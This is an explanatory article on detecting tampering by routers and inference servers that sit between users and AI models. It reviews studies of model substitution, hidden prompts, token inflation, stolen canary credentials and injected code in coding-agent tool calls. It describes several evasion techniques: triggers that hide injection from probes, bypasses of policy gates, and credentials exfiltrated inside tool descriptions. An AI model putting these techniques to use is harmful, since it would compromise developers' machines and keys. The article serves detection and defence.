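# Detecting tampering in AI model serving: active tests and passive observation

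## How an AI model is served, and two ways to look for tampering

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Few users run such a model themselves. Most use programs that send requests over the internet to an inference server, a computer with graphics processors (GPUs) that holds the weights in memory and computes the reply. The provider, the company that operates the server, usually charges by the token.

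Other parties often stand between the user and the provider. A router is a service that forwards requests for a model to a provider and returns the replies; sellers also call it a relay or a gateway. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that people use routers for lower prices, easier payment or models they cannot get in their region. The arrangement is common. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large router, and found 25 interactive ones where choosing a different destination for requests makes sense. Of these, 23 accept the user's own key or a custom address. Agents, which are programs that act on a model's replies, also involve tool endpoints, which are services that run a search, query a database or change a file at the model's request.

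The operator of any link in this chain, or an intruder who has taken it over, can change or copy what passes through it, and the user may not see any difference. Someone who suspects this can study the records the chain already produces, or send test requests and check the responses.

### One request, link by link

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that no longer builds. The agent sends a request containing the name of the model to use, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the developer's message, a list of tools the model may call, and sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is.

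When a request reaches the router, the router checks the developer's key, picks one of the provider accounts that its operator holds, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, and records token usage for billing, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). TLS, the standard encryption of web traffic, protects the connection from developer to router, and a separate TLS connection runs from router to provider. Between the two, the router decrypts the request and holds all of it in plain text. An outsider on the network would have to defeat the encryption to read the request, but the router's operator can read it because the user set the program to send requests there. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced a cryptographic check that the reply is the one the model produced.

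The operator of a router can rewrite the system prompt, so a model's answer when asked its name is weak evidence of which model it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed the sentence "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" before questions to three models from other companies. The models then identified themselves correctly far less often.

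The operator can also change which model answers. Cai and colleagues list the likely substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a variant with extra training, or a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. The operator can send only some requests to the cheaper model.

Changes to sampling settings are harder to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit for substituted models flagged a different base model in 78% of trials, but flagged a slight change in temperature, the main sampling setting, in only 8%, barely above its false alarm rate. The paper presents this as a merit, since the audit is meant to catch substitution and ignore honest retuning, but it also makes the audit a poor way to detect altered settings.

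Wu and colleagues point out that routers make some changes that are not tampering, such as converting formats, storing and reusing replies, and falling back on another model when the user has agreed to it. A change is tampering when nobody disclosed it, and users cannot tell from a reply whether that is the case.

The next stage is the inference server, whose operator can make all the alterations just described. The weights are also exposed to attack there. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this attack on NVIDIA GPUs and cut the accuracy of models in GPU memory by up to 80%. The bibliography of *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists a successor, GPUThor, aimed at GPUs with error-correcting memory, and a further NVIDIA security notice of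 August 2026. These attacks leave the weights file on disk intact, so an operator who checks only the file will not detect them.

The reply now travels back through the router. For an agent, the reply contains text for the developer to read and a tool call, which is a structured instruction that the developer's software carries out. Luo and colleagues stress that the agent's next action depends only on the tool call. A router could leave the text unchanged and replace the name of a package in an install command with the name of a lookalike that contains malicious code. If the text no longer matches the command, the router can send the altered draft back to the same model, at the user's expense, to have the text reworded to fit. The tampering is then nearly invisible in the conversation log. Liu and colleagues caught nine routers injecting code.

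The model requests tool calls, and the program executes them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the program sends a request with its list of tools, receives a tool call, executes it, sends the output back in a second request, and receives an answer or more tool calls. If the tool is an outside service, the program often reaches it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for these calls. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls a tool named "search" with one argument, "otters". The endpoint that receives such a call can return a false result or do something more than search. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, any copy of the endpoint can answer any request, so a single corrupted copy among several would affect only some calls. The result then passes through the router on its way to the model, which gives the router's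 operator a second chance to tamper.

The last step is billing. The provider or the router reports how many tokens it processed, and the user has little to check this against. Some tokens that the user never sees are legitimate. OpenAI, for example, inserts tool descriptions into the system message and bills them as input. Many models also produce long hidden reasoning before a short answer, and *Token Inflation* (2026) points out that users can't see whether it has been padded, because it is hidden by design. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) reports an audit of 15 commercial services, 7 of which behaved as if they inflated their output. For input, Wu and colleagues found five routers that reported 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

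When several intermediaries handle one request, a bad reply may show that something is wrong without showing where.

### Copying leaves the reply unchanged

All the tampering described so far changes something that reaches the user. A router can also store whole conversations, or scan them for passwords and keys, while still returning exactly what the model wrote. No comparison of replies, however sensitive, can detect this.

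Testers can still detect the theft of a key later, when the thief uses it. They therefore plant canary credentials, which are working but worthless keys, and watch for their use. Liu and colleagues found that 17 routers used the ones they planted. Copying a conversation produces no such signal if nobody acts on the copy.

### Active tests, passive observation and the reference

Passive observation means looking for signs of tampering in logs or ordinary traffic and replies, without sending requests designed to detect it. For example, a developer might read last month's invoices and notice that the input tokens per request doubled even though the program hadn't changed.

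An active test sends requests, called probes, chosen so that a tampered system should respond differently from an untampered one. For example, a probe can offer the model a tool and forbid its use in the same request. An untampered system should return no tool call. Wu and colleagues tried this on 20 routers. Four returned tool calls in the first round of testing, and none did in the second.

Unlike that probe, most have no single right answer, so the tester needs a reference, a set of replies known to come from the genuine system. Wu and colleagues put the same questions to the routers and to the official services of OpenAI and Anthropic, and used the official replies as the reference. If a model's developer has published its weights, the tester can produce a reference by running the model. For a closed model, the official service is usually the only source. Comparing against it can expose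 a router whose replies differ from the provider's, but if the provider's own servers are compromised, the reference is compromised too.

How a person can check for tampering depends on what they have access to. A user has the replies, the bill and sometimes log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned at least some log probabilities. The operator of a server or router also has the logs, the machines, the stored weights and the configuration. With a trusted copy of the model, an operator can run logged requests again and compare the results. A provider can also sign its replies so that later changes are detectable.

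An intruder can undo part of that advantage by tampering with the logs. The attacker in Xie and colleagues' analysis is a dishonest operator who can run any code inside the router and read and write its databases. An intruder with the same access could change or delete log entries, and a flaw in the router's software may be enough to let one in. Probes from outside avoid this problem because the tester keeps the replies on a separate machine. However, an attacker who recognises a probe can answer it honestly and tamper with everything else. Xie and colleagues describe routers that alter a tool call only under a trigger, such as a certain keyword or a certain number of requests, so that a tester with a limited set of probes sees nothing wrong.

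### Why honest replies differ

A genuine model often gives different replies to the same prompt, so an active test that sends one prompt to both the suspect service and the genuine model cannot treat any difference between the replies as evidence of tampering.

Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities and may draw the next token at random. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the usual conversion is

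$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. At zero, by convention, the server always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random. Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next scores, so one different draw can change everything after it. In an agent, it can lead to a different tool call.

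Servers can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the sum. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. On a server, the order changes because of batching. The server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the GPU routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the numbers computed for one's own request. A common earlier explanation was that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects it because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result every time.

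Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", after which the texts diverged. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a tester cannot assume that a given server uses them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes this variation as present in production systems.

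Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve, and the length of its replies varied by some 9,000 tokens. The margin between the two most likely words can be very narrow. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

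Honest providers also make larger changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that they may put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it. The same open-weight model can also perform differently across providers, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes to differences in prompt templates, rounding of the weights and serving software. A useful test has to check whether the suspect replies differ from the reference by more than honest replies differ from each other.

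### False-positive rate and detection rate

A test of that kind will sometimes flag an honest system or miss a tampered one. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest systems that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of tampered systems that it flags. Which systems count as honest depends on the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, a false positive is a flag on a service that runs the advertised model in the same configuration as the reference.

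Wu and colleagues used simulations to measure their test's detection and false-positive rates. They took real answers to 25 questions, mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models in known proportions, and generated 1,000 simulated routers for each mixture. The test flagged none of the honest routers. It flagged 94.1% of routers when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied about 10% of the answers in place of Claude Opus 5, but only 4.0% when GPT-6 Luna supplied about 25% of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra. A detection rate therefore means little without the name of the substitute and its share of the traffic. These detection rates are probably higher than they would be on other questions, since the cheaper models tended to get the chosen questions wrong in earlier trials. The simulations also drew repeatedly on the same small pool of answers, and Wu and colleagues decline to infer a general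 false-positive rate from the lack of false positives.

When tampering is rare, even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 routers substitute a cheaper model, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 honest routers, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because only 20 of 69 flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% instead would leave about 10 false flags and 18 correct ones.

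## Two studies of model routers: planted credentials, executed commands and token counts

Two groups tested commercial and free routers in 2026 and reached different results on the most dangerous kind of tampering. Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent through 428 routers and found nine that replaced the agent's commands with an attacker's. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 replies from a sample of 20 routers and found no confirmed cases of injected code. These results are compatible because the groups sampled different markets and sent different kinds of request.

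### Running a coding agent through 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Shopify and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. Most of the free ones run one of two open-source programs. The sample excludes invitation-only routers and those that companies run for themselves. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, calls it a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to have problems, so the study's percentages are weak evidence about well-known commercial routers.

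*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an essay based on the paper's full text, describes the procedure. For each router, the researchers registered an account and connected a coding agent to it. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do no real damage. It worked on randomly selected tasks, some written by the researchers and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public collection of command-line tasks. Such tasks lead a model to return tool calls that run shell commands, install packages and change files. The sandbox executed every tool call while the researchers' software recorded network connections, file changes and unexpected processes. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases and labeled each one harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

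Executing the commands gave the researchers evidence they might have missed by only reading them. An install command with one wrong letter in the package name looks ordinary, but the package may contact an attacker's server once it runs. The method also doesn't need a genuine reply for comparison, because the evidence is what the command does. A short test would still miss a harmful package that stays inactive for a week. Tampering is especially dangerous for this kind of agent because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a command it executes has the same authority as the developer.

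The researchers also sent bait through the routers. It consisted of canary credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50 of ether. The results were:

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
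| Used an AWS canary credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the wallet | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They did not count suspicious but unclear changes, so more than nine routers probably injected code.

The table doesn't show that paid routers are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) was injecting, compared with 2% of the free ones, and with so few paid routers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of credential theft among paid routers is also weak evidence that they are safer. If paid routers used canary credentials at the free routers' rate of 4.25%, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

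*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) objects that the study counts compromised routers without observing the agent that receives the altered reply. Liu and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in a separate laboratory test. They built a malicious router, called Mine, and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether the reply matched what the provider had sent. Commands with a replaced download address arrived in a valid format every time, and those with a replaced package name did so 99.6% of the time. So the programs accept altered tool calls as well formed, though a permission prompt or a sandbox could still stop the command before it runs.

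### What the use of a canary credential proves

Liu and colleagues counted a canary credential as used only when it later produced activity on AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use it, so its use is strong evidence that somebody copied it.

The use of a planted credential shows that the route leaks keys, but it is weaker evidence of who is responsible. Routers often buy access from other routers. In one example from the paper, a developer buys from a Taobao reseller, who pools keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Each of these parties can read the whole request, and the developer knows only the first. *The Cost of Proxies* adds that an automated credential scanner or a compromised server further along the route could produce the same signal. The same uncertainty applies to the emptied wallet. This hardly matters to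 a developer choosing a router, because the route is leaking keys whoever is responsible. Someone who wants to accuse a particular operator needs more evidence.

An unused canary credential is much weaker evidence than a used one, because a thief may store keys for later, sell them, or collect only certain kinds. Software that scans traffic for keys typically looks for known patterns, such as the "AKIA" at the start of many AWS keys, and a thief who wants only OpenAI keys would ignore the AWS bait. The study's count of 17 routes that leaked credentials is therefore a minimum.

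### Triggers, and how many probes it takes to find one

Two of the free routers injected code only under certain conditions. One began after 50 requests. The other did so only when the project was written in Rust or Go and the session appeared to run in "YOLO mode", in which the agent executes commands without asking the user. Liu and colleagues list other conditions that a router could use, such as the name of the tool or the time.

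Suppose that tampering occurs at random on a fraction $q$ of requests. One probe misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent probes all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

For some values of $q$ and $n$, the chance of missing the tampering is:

| Share of requests altered | 10 probes | 50 probes | 300 probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 4.9% |
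| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

A tester who wants at most a 5% chance of missing tampering needs 299 probes if it affects 1% of requests, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every altered reply, so the real numbers are higher.

However, neither of the triggers that Liu and colleagues found works at random. With the 50-request trigger, the chance of a miss is 100% for the first 50 probes and may fall to almost zero soon afterwards. If the router counts requests separately for each account, a tester who opens a new account for every short test will never see the tampering. With the other trigger, $q$ is zero for any probe that concerns a Python project, so repeating such probes would never reveal the tampering, but a single unattended session on a Rust project might be enough to reveal it.

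Repeating one probe is therefore a poor way to test a router that attacks selectively. It is better to vary the programming language, the tools, the length of the session and the degree of supervision. The long agent sessions on varied tasks varied some of these conditions, which is presumably why they exposed both triggers. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may not have met the conditions for other triggers, and conclude that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign."

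### Honest routers with unsafe suppliers

A router's operator can be honest and still send traffic through someone who isn't. Liu and colleagues studied this with two further experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 on it, including more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had picked up the key. The experiment shows that the holder of a shared key can see the work of people who have never heard of them. In at least one session, several credentials appeared in the traffic.

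In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy routers with known weaknesses or weak passwords and waited for others to find them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys used 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. They received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though many of these attempts were probably general scanning. Later, other people added the decoys to working chains of routers. The decoys then processed about 2 billion tokens, and 99 credentials passed through them in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

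In 401 of those 440 sessions, the agent was already executing commands without asking. An attacker in the researchers' position would not have needed a subtle trigger, since a plainly rewritten command would have run. The researchers kept only summary data and hashes, which are short codes that identify the original data without containing it.

The experiment does not measure how common such chains are, because the decoys attracted operators who look for weak routers. But it does show that a clean test result applies only to the route the probes took, since a chain can change at any time without the user's knowledge.

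### Looking for altered commands in ordinary traffic

Developers who can't test a router thoroughly might instead inspect each tool call as it arrives. Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a developer can install without help from the router or the provider. The researchers used examples generated by their own scripts, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

Anomaly screening is the closest of the three to pure passive observation. It scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random the argument text looks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of replaced package names and 50.9% of injections that depended on a trigger.

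That false-positive rate is high for an agent that makes many tool calls. A session with 200 harmless calls would produce about 13 false flags. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and essentially none of the replaced package names.

Altered package names are difficult to detect by screening because the altered command still looks ordinary. Changing `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts` leaves the command's structure intact, and the screening has no original to compare it with. In an active test, the tester asks the model to install a particular package and can check that the name in the reply matches exactly. However, the router may leave the tester's request alone and alter someone else's.

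The strongest of the three defences was a policy gate, which blocks any shell command that downloads from a site or installs a package not on its approved lists. The researchers tried it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 attacks. Of the attacks, 500 had a replaced download address and 500 had a replaced package name. The gate blocked all the attacks and 1.0% of the harmless commands, which were downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, either by hosting the harmful file on an approved site or by having a harmless-looking command run a script already on the machine.

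According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the paper describes the gate in two ways. In one passage the gate checks only the sites, and in another it also checks packages. The difference matters because a replaced package can come from the same approved site as the genuine one, so a gate with no package list would let it through.

The remaining defence is for the developer to log every request and reply, which takes about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log doesn't block attacks, but after a canary credential or a public report exposes a router, the developer can use it to work out which sessions went through that router and which keys to replace. On its own, the log has the same weakness as the screening, because it records the altered command without the original. A signature from the provider would let the developer check that the command matches what the model wrote, but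 it wouldn't stop the router from copying keys from the request.

### Comparing 20 routers with the official services

Wu and colleagues studied a different part of the market. They tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and sent all requests from the United States. They chose routers that let individuals sign up, and for most of the sample they also required an English interface, public prices, payment by card or PayPal and a minimum deposit of $15 or less. Ten routers charged less than the official services, and the other ten charged the same or more.

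In the main test, the researchers compared each router's answers with official answers to 25 factual and reasoning questions, each asked five times. They flagged a router if its share of correct answers differed from the official share by more than chance would readily explain.

In the first round, the researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap routers and two of the other ten. The largest gap was at a cheap router that answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. If price made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that cheap routers are worse. A stricter way of counting flags lowered that figure to 2%, but the researchers added it after seeing the first result and do not treat it as stronger evidence.

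A low score can also have causes other than model substitution. A router could pass every request to the genuine model and still score badly if it adds instructions, which can greatly affect accuracy. One flagged router appeared to wrap each request in the instructions of a coding program. In an early pilot, Opus got 6 of 40 questions right when the researchers told it to refuse explicitly if it did not know an answer, and 20 right after they removed that instruction.

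The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of router and model. Nine were flagged both times and 19 neither time. Five lost their flag and two gained one, so one in five changed status.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Three of the five lost flags were based on differences of less than 9 percentage points, near the limit of what the test can detect. Other changes are less likely to be noise. One router's deficit on the Astra questions fell from 24 points to 3, and another's from 18 to less than 1. A router that had matched the official service in the first round fell 25 points behind in the second. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other replies to the same question were correct. An older model answering some of the requests would produce that pattern.

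Wu and colleagues did not run the equivalent retest on the official services alone, so they can't say how often an unchanged service would gain or lose a flag. The official scores varied between collections, from 95.2% to 99.2% for Astra. This variation could account for the small differences but not a gap of 20 points.

The test of forbidden tool calls gave an even less stable result, since the four routers that failed it in the first round all passed in the second. Of the 30 calls they returned, 24 came from one router, and all 30 named a dummy tool called "noop". A fault in converting the reply between formats could have produced the calls, or the provider behind the router may have ignored the setting. Nothing in these results suggests an attack. The official services returned no such calls, so the routers did break an explicit instruction, but the test cannot show where or why this happened.

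### Counting tokens

For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens. For the same request, two routers reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. For all three routers, 4,224 of these were cached tokens, which are input the provider has already processed and charges for at a lower rate. A fourth router reported a similar number of extra tokens, and a fifth, the one with the coding instructions, reported about 59,500 extra tokens on a typical Opus question.

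A long hidden system prompt, the same for every request, would explain a fixed surplus of mostly cached tokens, but so would a false token count. Wu and colleagues could not tell which it was, because the router supplies the count and outsiders cannot see what it sent to the provider.

The researchers could check whether customers pay for the surplus at six routers that let users read their account balance by program. At all six, the balance fell by exactly the reported tokens multiplied by the listed prices, to the cent. One of these routers had a large surplus. Based on its reported tokens and listed prices, the second-round tests should have cost $1.20107, and it deducted $1.2011. A customer who checked the arithmetic on the bill would have found it correct. At that router's prices, the input for the 36-token question cost about 17 times what 36 ordinary tokens would have cost, though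 the charge was less than a tenth of a cent.

An active test detects this surplus more easily than reading invoices does. An extra 4,400 tokens would be easy to overlook in a coding session with 100,000 tokens of context, but they are obvious in a short probe with a known official count. The probe also costs almost nothing, and one reply is enough.

A tester should still expect small discrepancies. Three routers reported fewer tokens than the official service on at least one model, by 97 to 355 tokens. A difference of a few hundred tokens in either direction can come from ordinary additions or a different way of counting, so it is poor grounds for an accusation.

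The five routers with surpluses above 4,000 tokens were among the six that the accuracy test flagged in both rounds. Hidden instructions could cause both problems, since they add input and can make the answers worse. The overlap suggests counting tokens first and running the longer accuracy test afterwards, but it comes from only 20 routers and did not hold for every model. One router reported the surplus for Astra in the second round, even though its Astra answers matched the official ones.

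### Why one study found injected code and the other did not

Wu and colleagues looked for injections by asking the routers for ordinary code and set-up instructions. They sent 50 requests for each combination of router and model, in both rounds, and sent the same requests to the official services. Software searched the replies for misspelled package names, unexpected web addresses, dangerous commands and encoded text. It flagged 64 replies in the first round, 16 of them from the official services, and 43 router replies in the second. The researchers read all the flagged replies and judged them harmless.

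The number of clean replies puts an upper limit on how common injections could be. If a share $p$ of replies contained an injection that the screening would catch, the chance that 3,332 independent replies were all clean would be $(1-p)^{3332}$. This is the same formula as for missed triggers. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3332} \approx 0.0009.$$

So, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.09% of replies contain such an injection. The approximation $3/n$, for zero findings in $n$ trials, gives the same limit.

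The calculation treats the 3,332 replies as independent, but they came from a small number of routers that answered the same few dozen prompts repeatedly. If a router never tampers with this kind of request, its hundredth clean reply adds almost no information to the first. Counting routers may be more realistic. The first-round replies came from 19 routers, and zero out of 19 gives an upper limit of about 15%.

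That limit is well above the rate in the larger study, where 9 of 428 routers (2.1%) injected code. If routers in the smaller study injected code at the same rate and the test always caught it, there would still be a 67% chance of finding none among 19. Finding no injections is therefore no evidence that this part of the market is safer.

The screening's detection rate is also unknown. The 0.09% limit applies to confirmed injections, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit the true share of malicious replies.

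The type of request probably also made a difference. Liu and colleagues counted only rewritten tool calls, which they obtained from an agent working on a project, running commands and carrying credentials. Wu and colleagues sent standalone requests with no credentials or history, and executed nothing. A router that rewrites only tool calls would have had little to alter in the replies to those requests.

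Of the triggers seen in the field, the one for unattended sessions in Rust or Go would have hidden a router completely from the smaller study, because the study's standalone requests were not part of any such session. The 50-request delay alone would probably not have hidden one, because the study planned to send each router 185 requests per model (135 questions and 50 code requests).

The available data don't show how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the routers sampled and how much from the requests sent. To find out, someone would have to send both kinds of request through the same routers. Until then, a developer who uses an agent should give more weight to the study that ran one.

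### Decoy inference servers

A decoy can also stand in for the inference server itself. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a program that imitates several kinds of AI server without running a model. It answers every request with a prepared reply, records what the visitor tried to do and executes nothing. A firewall rule prevents it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker cannot use it against anyone else.

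They ran it on one machine for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of these addresses, 71% sent only one request. Most requests were for the home page or a list of available models.

The most serious finding was 601 requests from three addresses, each containing a program for stealing credentials. The requests targeted LiteLLM, a widely used program for running a router. LiteLLM's function for testing the connection to a tool endpoint can start any command the caller specifies. On a real server, the stolen credentials would have travelled back to the attacker inside the server's own reply, disguised as the description of a tool. An operator would have needed to monitor the content of replies to detect the theft, because watching only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it.

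Hammouchi and Lenzini had also prepared canary credentials, but nobody used them. They attribute this partly to not having circulated the credentials anywhere that thieves look for them. The router study sent its bait directly to the people under suspicion. Skilled attackers may also have recognised the decoy and left. The decoy answers in milliseconds, while a real model takes seconds, and it cannot solve even a simple problem that isn't in its prepared replies.

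An operator can use such a decoy to learn which attacks to expect and which functions to close off. But the decoy records only what outsiders send to it, so it won't show whether someone has already altered the operator's real server.

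## Testing whether the advertised model is the one that answers

Wu and colleagues judged routers by their share of correct answers, which ignores most of what a reply contains. Two models can score the same on a quiz and still word their answers differently, pick different "random" numbers and make different mistakes. Several groups have used these differences to build more sensitive tests for model substitution. In all of them, the tester can only send requests to the suspect service and read the replies.

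### Comparing two sets of replies

In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing (MET), which later researchers use as a standard of comparison. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to the genuine model, whose replies serve as the reference. MET then takes the replies in pairs and records at what share of positions the two texts have the same character. If $k$ is that share, $P$ the set of reference replies and $Q$ the set of suspect replies, the squared distance between the sets is

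$$D^2 = \overline{k(P,P)} + \overline{k(Q,Q)} - 2\,\overline{k(P,Q)},$$

where each bar means an average over pairs. Suppose that two reference replies agree at 40% of positions on average, and that two suspect replies do too. If a reference reply and a suspect reply also agree at 40%, the distance is zero. If they agree at only 30%, it is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The tester flags the service only if its distance is larger than two sets of genuine replies would usually show.

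*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A flag meant that the service's replies followed a different pattern from the reference, but it did not identify the cause.

The rank-based uniformity test (RUT), by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, needs only one suspect reply per prompt, but the tester must have access to the genuine model's token probabilities. The tester runs the genuine model many times on the same prompt, scores every reply by how highly the genuine model ranks its tokens, and notes where the suspect reply's score falls among the others. With 100 genuine replies, a suspect reply from the same model is equally likely to land in any of 101 places. Over many prompts, replies from a different model tend to land in some places more than others.

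### Asking for random choices

When asked for a random number, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* introduced IRIS in July 2026, an audit that uses these biases to identify models. Its probes ask for a coin flip, a digit, a number within a range, or a short string such as eight random digits. They have no correct answer that a model could have memorised, and the same probes work for every model.

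The tester first collects replies from the genuine model and from likely substitutes. Software converts each reply into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit appears, which digits follow which, and how long the runs of a single symbol are. A classifier trained on these measurements estimates, for any new reply $y$, the probability that the genuine model wrote it. The reply's score is

$$s(y) = -\log \hat{P}(\text{genuine} \mid y),$$

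so a reply typical of the genuine model scores near zero and an untypical one scores high. To check for complete substitution, the tester averages the scores of the suspect replies and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on genuine replies.

IRIS also fixes the number of probes before the tester contacts the suspect service, so the tester can't keep asking until a difference turns up by chance. On the labelled replies, the error rate falls roughly as $e^{a-Im}$, where $m$ is the number of replies, and a pilot with up to four replies at a time is enough to estimate $a$ and $I$. If $a$ were 0 and $I$ were 0.5, ten replies would bring the error rate below 1%. Estimates from such small pilots are slightly optimistic, so IRIS uses cautious values for both. In a trial on six models of the Qwen3 family, this planning reached the target reliability for 87% of model pairs with about nine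 probes on average, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of probes.

Collecting more replies makes identification much more accurate. Among 17 commercial and open models on OpenRouter, IRIS identified the right model 68% of the time from one eight-digit string and 98% of the time from 32 such strings. Asking for longer strings did not consistently improve accuracy. At temperature zero, repeating the request adds no information because the model returns the same string each time.

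GateScope, a tool by Lin, Wan and colleagues, also uses classifiers but trains them on replies to a fixed set of 55 questions about a model's capabilities. Its developers used it to record silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies at working gateways.

### Asking for numbers at the edge of a model's knowledge

The facts a model recalls can also identify it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, looks for numerical facts that one model recalls consistently and other models do not. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and its third version adds tests from September.

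Questions about moderately obscure facts are useful for telling models apart. Every capable model gives the same boiling point for water, while even the genuine model gives a different number each time if the compound is obscure enough. In trials on four models, a model repeated its stored answers to moderately obscure questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. For common facts, other models matched the stored answers 78% to 96% of the time. For very obscure facts, the model matched its own stored answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

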